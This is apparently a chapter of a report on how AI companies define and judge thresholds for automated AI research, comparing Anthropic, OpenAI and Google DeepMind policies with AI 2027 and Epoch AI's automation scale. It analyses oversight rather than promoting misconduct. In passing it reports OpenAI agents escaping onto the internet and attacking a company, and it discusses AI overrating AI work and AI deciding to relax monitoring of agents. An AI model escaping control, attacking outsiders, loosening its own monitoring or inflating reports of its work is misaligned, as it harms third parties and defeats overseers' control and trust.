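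Anthropic may be close to its threshold, according to rough figures in METR's assessment of the company. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace is 2 times the old one and would have been 1.2 times without AI's growing role. The threshold is double that second figure, or 2.4, so the observed pace falls short. However, AI already helped somewhat in the earlier period, so the pace without any significant AI contribution could be lower than 1.2. If it were 1 or below, Anthropic would meet the threshold.

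The reported doubling also covered only certain tasks, while the threshold concerns overall capabilities. METR's attribution was a guess. With numbers this rough, two honest assessors could disagree. The baseline will become harder to estimate with each new generation of models, because the time when AI contributed little will be further in the past.

### What Anthropic must do

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final judgement about risk. They share it with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that competitors' models are just as risky, the board and the trust must both approve.

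Crossing the threshold does not automatically stop development. Anthropic separates its own plans from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its plans include ambitious security research, central logs of all critical AI development, and systematic tests of Claude's behaviour. It has already carried out some of these plans. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company completed one goal, an internal system meant to find ways around its safeguards as well as the outsiders it pays to do so.

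The industry recommendations are much more demanding. Under them, a developer should make a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states could not steal its models and cause a catastrophe with them, that its chief executive could not misuse them, and that the models do not have dangerous goals. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own.

Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a model above the threshold, it will wait until it can argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will wait until its own precautions are as good. Neither promise applies in a close race against less careful companies, which is also when the pressure to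 automate research would be greatest. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace, but it remains free to pause anyway.

### Google DeepMind's two levels

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, sets separate thresholds for the acceleration and automation of machine-learning research. The company calls its thresholds critical capability levels, meaning points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company did nothing to reduce that risk. A model reaches the acceleration level once developers have used it to speed up AI development and AI progress has become substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the automation level when it can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

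Google DeepMind's acceleration level requires a substantial acceleration but doesn't quantify it. The threshold would be the lowest of the three companies' if a 30% increase counted as substantial, and roughly level with Anthropic's if it took a doubling. Like OpenAI's lagging indicator, it requires the acceleration to have already happened, whereas Anthropic can act on an acceleration it expects.

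The automation level describes what AI is able to do, so the company could reach it without replacing anybody. It probably requires that AI could do the work of every such team, though "any" could also mean just one. Even if it means every team, people might still choose which teams to have and how to divide the chips among them. The level would then fall short of RAND's criterion by about as much as Anthropic's substitution test does.

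Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has been in force since 17 April 2026. It keeps critical capability levels for machine-learning research and puts them in the same chapter as misalignment, the risk that AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. Combining them makes sense because an AI system with unintended goals is more dangerous if it also does the research. With version 3.1, Google DeepMind (2025) also introduced "tracked" capability levels. This chapter has one for stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to act undetected and to understand its own circumstances.

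Before Google DeepMind releases a model that has reached a critical level, it reviews a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level. In 2025 it extended this review to large-scale internal use of models that reach a critical level in machine-learning research. Without that extension, the threshold would have had little effect, because automated research happens inside the company before any release.

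### Companies that grade themselves

All three companies decide whether they have crossed their own thresholds, and each stands to lose time and money if it has. The evidence that they judge themselves too leniently comes mainly from cybersecurity. After OpenAI's agents escaped onto the internet and attacked another company in July 2026, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that OpenAI had been treating its newest model as High. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. The article also included the view that Critical might require a more severe kind of vulnerability. Outsiders would have much less to examine in a dispute over whether an agent was a superhuman research scientist than they did in this case, where there was a specific attack to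 argue about.

Honest companies can also miss a significant acceleration. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that it had not always noticed one immediately and might miss one again.

According to the critique of OpenAI's red line, self-improvement was the only category in the GPT-5.5 system card (the safety report that accompanies the model) without an external evaluator. Government institutes and specialist firms had tested the model for biological and cyber risks. The critique calls for independent bodies to decide whether a model has crossed the red line.

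In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that the outside assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. The arrangement includes secure on-site access, conversations with employees and rules on conflicts of interest. This is a real improvement, but an assessor who checks whether monitoring works is not necessarily judging how close OpenAI is to the Critical threshold.

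Anthropic has the most detailed rules on outside review, but they are partly circular. It must commission a full external review when a risk report covers a model above the AI research threshold and omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important. But Anthropic decides whether the model is above the threshold, and if it wrongly concludes that the model is below, it doesn't have to commission the review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review in any case, which helps if it suspects a mistake. Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year, but only of whether it followed its procedures.

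*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomes the new risk reports for their transparency but notes that they still largely rely on self-reporting. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review on a Substack newsletter about frontier AI risk, similarly faults Google DeepMind for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

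Some people at the companies accept the objection. In Kumari's *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests that frameworks like his company's and Anthropic's could eventually become mandatory standards, with third-party auditors, governments or international bodies involved.

A common standard would need a common measure, which is hard to find. In the first proposal, which InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported in December, OpenAI calls for shared capability limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. Pachocki acknowledged that laboratories would struggle to compare their scores and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity might therefore have missed most of the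 improvement from o1 to o3, which OpenAI cites as an example of a generational improvement and which was largely a gain in reasoning. OpenAI's published scores also come from internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

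## The milestones of AI 2027 and the automation scale of Epoch AI

AI companies use their thresholds to decide when to add safeguards. Two outside groups describe progress towards full automation for other purposes. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation, predicts when AI will reach certain milestones and how much faster research will then go. Epoch AI grades how much of each research task AI does today, but does not predict how this will affect the pace of research.

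### AI 2027's coder and researcher

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, founded the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario AI 2027 in April 2025. One of his co-authors, Eli Lifland, ranked first in RAND's forecasting initiative. Another contributor summarised the plot in *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten. In the scenario, AI agents improve gradually through 2026, coding agents substantially speed up AI research in 2027, and the resulting intelligence explosion leads to superintelligence by early 2028.

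The scenario's supplements define the milestones along the way. A superhuman coder can do the coding work of an AI company's best engineer, but faster and cheaply enough for the company to run many copies. Under the timelines supplement's definition, the company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, and each agent must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. Coding here includes implementing experiments but not thinking of them or prioritizing them. A superhuman AI researcher can do the whole job of the best human AI researcher, again faster and cheaply enough to run many copies.

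The takeoff supplement assigns the coder a speed-up of 5 and the researcher a speed-up of 25. These figures cover only algorithmic progress, so a company with superhuman coders would make as much algorithmic progress in one week as its human staff alone would make in five. Overall progress would speed up less. If algorithms and computing power contribute equally, as in Anthropic's example, the coder would make overall progress 3 times as fast and the researcher 13 times as fast.

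The superhuman AI researcher comes closest to full automation as Sarma and colleagues at RAND describe it, because it could set a research agenda and design its own successor. But it is a more demanding standard, since an AI system that set itself a mediocre agenda and slowly built a slightly better successor would meet RAND's criterion without being superhuman at anything. The superhuman coder is closer to the looser wording of Negele and colleagues, AI that automates "most" of its own improvement, because coding may well be most of the work when measured in hours.

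### Why automating coding falls short

The best evidence on those hours predates AI agents that could do much of the work. For *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), Epoch AI's David Owen interviewed eight researchers from companies, non-profits and universities. He asked what their work consisted of, how much of it AI would automate within five years, and what it would mean if AI could pass certain tests of research engineering. One test was to replace part of a model's architecture and retrain the model, and another was to find a subtle bug in code that runs on AI chips.

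All eight researchers expected engineering to drive automation over those five years, but they disagreed, mainly about when. Two thought agents would write code and run experiments from plain-language instructions, two expected little more than better coding assistants, and the other four were in between. One researcher called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. The two most optimistic forecasts look much closer to the truth, though their dates were probably too late.

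The interviews also help explain why a superhuman coder is not a superhuman researcher. The researchers said that choosing hypotheses and planning were vital but quick, while coding and debugging took much of their time. In the full report, *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), Owen found that the researchers considered generating ideas harder to automate than engineering, and that they pointed to AI systems' weaknesses in reasoning, novelty and reliability. Reliability matters because when an agent reports that a new architecture doesn't work, the researcher has to find out whether the idea was bad or the agent made a mistake.

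One researcher estimated that an AI able to pass the architecture test would automate 60% of his time. If AI did that 60% instantly and he did the rest at his old pace, he would work 2.5 times as fast. A fivefold speed-up would require automating 80% of his time. So AI 2027's figure for the coder makes sense only if automated coding also changes how people do research, for example by letting them test many more ideas on small models before they commit a large cluster to one.

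There is some newer evidence that AI agents can do good engineering but poor research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish how often this happens. METR's assessment of Anthropic apparently points the same way. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that METR had concluded AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

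### The forecasts since AI 2027

The AI Futures Project has since replaced the superhuman coder with the automated coder, an AI system that can take over all of an AI company's coding work. The new milestone depends on whether the company could do without its human coders, not on a set number of copies or speed. People would still choose which research to do. Claude writes more than 90% of the code Anthropic merges, but engineers still direct much of that work, so Anthropic has not clearly reached the milestone.

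In December 2025, the project's model gave May 2031 as the representative date for an automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, 一色's commentary for a Japanese technology site, attributes the delay of about four years to physical limits included in the new model, such as shortages of power and chips and slow construction of data centres. The dates summarise wide probability distributions, so neither is a prediction for that specific month.

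The forecasts moved sharply in the other direction after METR published its assessment of Anthropic in November 2026. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses the AI Futures Project's latest update, which also covers a superhuman AI researcher able to fully automate AI research. Mowshowitz puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50% and presents this as a disagreement with the project, which implies that its estimate is 50% or more. Within a year, the project went from expecting an automated coder in 2031 to thinking that a full automated researcher is about as likely as not by the end of 2027.

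Mowshowitz notes that the forecast dates would be later if AI companies or governments slowed or paused development. He himself expects something close to a superhuman AI researcher to exist by the end of 2028, assuming that nobody does anything to slow down.

Whether reality is ahead of AI 2027 or behind it depends on the measure. METR estimated that the pace at Anthropic had doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and Mowshowitz calls this several months ahead of the scenario in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its own "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Naam concludes the opposite from OpenAI's records in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models completed 80% of the time grew far more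 slowly than AI 2027 had projected.

Both could be right, since they looked at different companies, and a lab's models can improve quickly on well-specified tasks while its agents still struggle with long, messy ones. Naam's measure seems more relevant to full automation, because a system that loses track of what it is doing on real research tasks cannot replace the people who do them. The pace of progress matters more for estimating how much time people have to prepare.

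### Epoch AI's six levels

Epoch AI's scale comes from an attempt to measure automation directly. Economists who study which jobs AI might affect often use O\*NET, a US database that lists the tasks in about 1,000 occupations, but its task descriptions are far too broad for measuring automation. The first task listed for computer research scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything they do.

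Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho, lists more than sixty tasks at frontier AI companies and rates each from 0 to 5. One group of tasks is monitoring training runs, which involves watching for problems and getting the run back on track. The examples in the right-hand column illustrate how that work might look at each level.

| Level | What AI does | Example: monitoring a training run |
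| --- | --- | --- |
| AL0, not used | Nothing useful | An engineer watches the charts and handles every problem alone |
| AL1, marginal | Occasional help that doesn't change how the work is done | The engineer asks AI what an error message means |
| AL2, assists | Speeds up parts of the task while a human drives and reviews everything | AI writes a script that highlights unusual readings |
| AL3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction while a human makes the decisions | AI traces a fault and drafts a fix, and the engineer decides whether to use it |
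| AL4, leads | Does most of the task from a high-level request while a human supervises and approves | Told to keep the run healthy overnight, AI finds a fault and prepares to restart from a saved copy, which the engineer approves |
| AL5, autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement | AI notices the fault, restarts the run and carries on |

The main change between AL3 and AL4 is that the human states a goal instead of giving instructions for each part. Between AL4 and AL5, the human mostly stops checking. Neither change necessarily makes the work faster. A three-month training run still takes about three months with an AI system watching it, unless the system prevents delays that a person would have missed.

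Denain, Kwon and Ho call their ratings quite subjective and list several other problems. Nobody knows which tasks AI must automate before an intelligence explosion can start, and one could start well before AI has automated all of them. Some tasks might disappear, such as writing memos to summarise results for colleagues, because AI systems may have other ways to communicate. If AI eventually makes progress by methods unlike those of human researchers, a list of human tasks could miss the change.

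The list also omits a decision that matters for safety. Pistillo and colleagues point out that it includes decisions such as which experiment to run next and whether to commit a large amount of computing power to a project, but not whether to relax the monitoring of AI agents. A company could report its automation levels accurately for every listed task without revealing that it had handed this decision to AI.

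### Anthropic's 26%

Anthropic adopted Epoch AI's scale for its R&D Automation Index. Campbell (2026) explains in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that "leads" has the same meaning as in Epoch AI's scale. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so more than 64% was at AL3, where people still make the decisions.

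Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built the index from internal records, including Slack messages. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. A model might overrate work that another model describes confidently. In October, Owen and Lynette Bye subtitled their Epoch AI article on whether AI can automate AI research "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". If the ratings were too generous by the same factor in both months, the rise would still be real, but human researchers would have to grade a sample of the same work to find out whether they were.

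Two data points are too few to extrapolate the rise reliably, though Epoch AI hoped that forecasters could eventually extrapolate from a measure like this. If February's figure was 1% and the share keeps growing by 25 percentage points every six months, it reaches 51% in February 2027. If instead the odds that Claude leads a piece of work keep multiplying at the same rate, which would produce an S-shaped curve, the share reaches about 92% by then.

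Human supervision at AL4 may also be weaker than it seems. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, note that the definition of "leads" does not require the human to understand the work. They quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more. They propose an oral examination in which staff explain a piece of research to independent auditors without help from AI. If staff can't explain it, development of that piece stops. An organisation could approve every result at AL4 and still fail such an exam, in which case its research would in practice be close to AL5.

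The 26% is also an average, so AI could lead an entire line of research without the figure showing it, as Pistillo and colleagues warn. Suppose a company has ten lines of research with ten equally large tasks each, and AI leads 26 of the 100 tasks. AI might lead two or three tasks in each line, with people closely involved everywhere. Or it might lead all ten tasks in two of the lines and six tasks elsewhere, and the company would still report 26%. In the second case, if one of the two lines is about making training more efficient, AI could be improving its successors while people only set goals and approve results.

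### How much automated research would speed up progress

How much faster AI would improve at a given milestone or automation level remains uncertain. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, ask what would happen if a million AI systems, each better than the best human researchers, worked on AI. They argue that existing answers rest on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve those answers.

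Sceptics argue that the parts of research that are hard to automate could slow overall progress, as in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. A shortage of chips could also slow progress. Pistillo and colleagues cite leading researchers who think a company with all the world's most brilliant people and a hundredth of the chips would probably make less progress than companies do now.

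Anthropic has quantified this argument. It estimated that to double overall progress, its staff's productivity gain would have to be roughly ten times as large as the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes that estimate. If the observed gain was fourfold, Anthropic's claim means that its staff would have to work 40 times as fast. The article offers a guess that five times would be enough, and says the AI Futures Project's model seems to imply about eight.

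These guesses lead to very different forecasts. Suppose that the pace of progress rises as a fixed power of how fast researchers work. Each guess then gives a different result if they all work 30 times as fast, which is the speed AI 2027 requires of a superhuman coder:

| Source of the guess | Research speed needed to double progress | Progress if research work is 30 times as fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
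| Redwood Research | 5 times | 4.3 times |
| AI Futures Project, as Redwood Research understands it | 8 times | 3.1 times |
| Anthropic | 40 times | 1.9 times |

On Anthropic's figure, even speeding up all research work thirtyfold would leave the overall pace well below the threefold increase that AI 2027 implies for superhuman coders, who speed up only the coding. Running many coders at once would close some of the gap. The table extrapolates from rough guesses about a doubling to much larger changes, so its ranking is more reliable than its exact numbers.

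Those who expect a large acceleration reply that many of today's bottlenecks are people. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic reports that Claude's sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Removing the wait would make those sessions up to five times as fast without any improvement in the model, which gives companies a strong reason to move work from AL4 to AL5. In Import AI, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark concedes that the objection about bottlenecks may be right and that there is little evidence AI can produce the rare insights that change a whole field. Even if AI improves only at engineering, he expects major changes, including firms that move faster and need less labour.

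METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding because, McCandlish wrote, it was commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.
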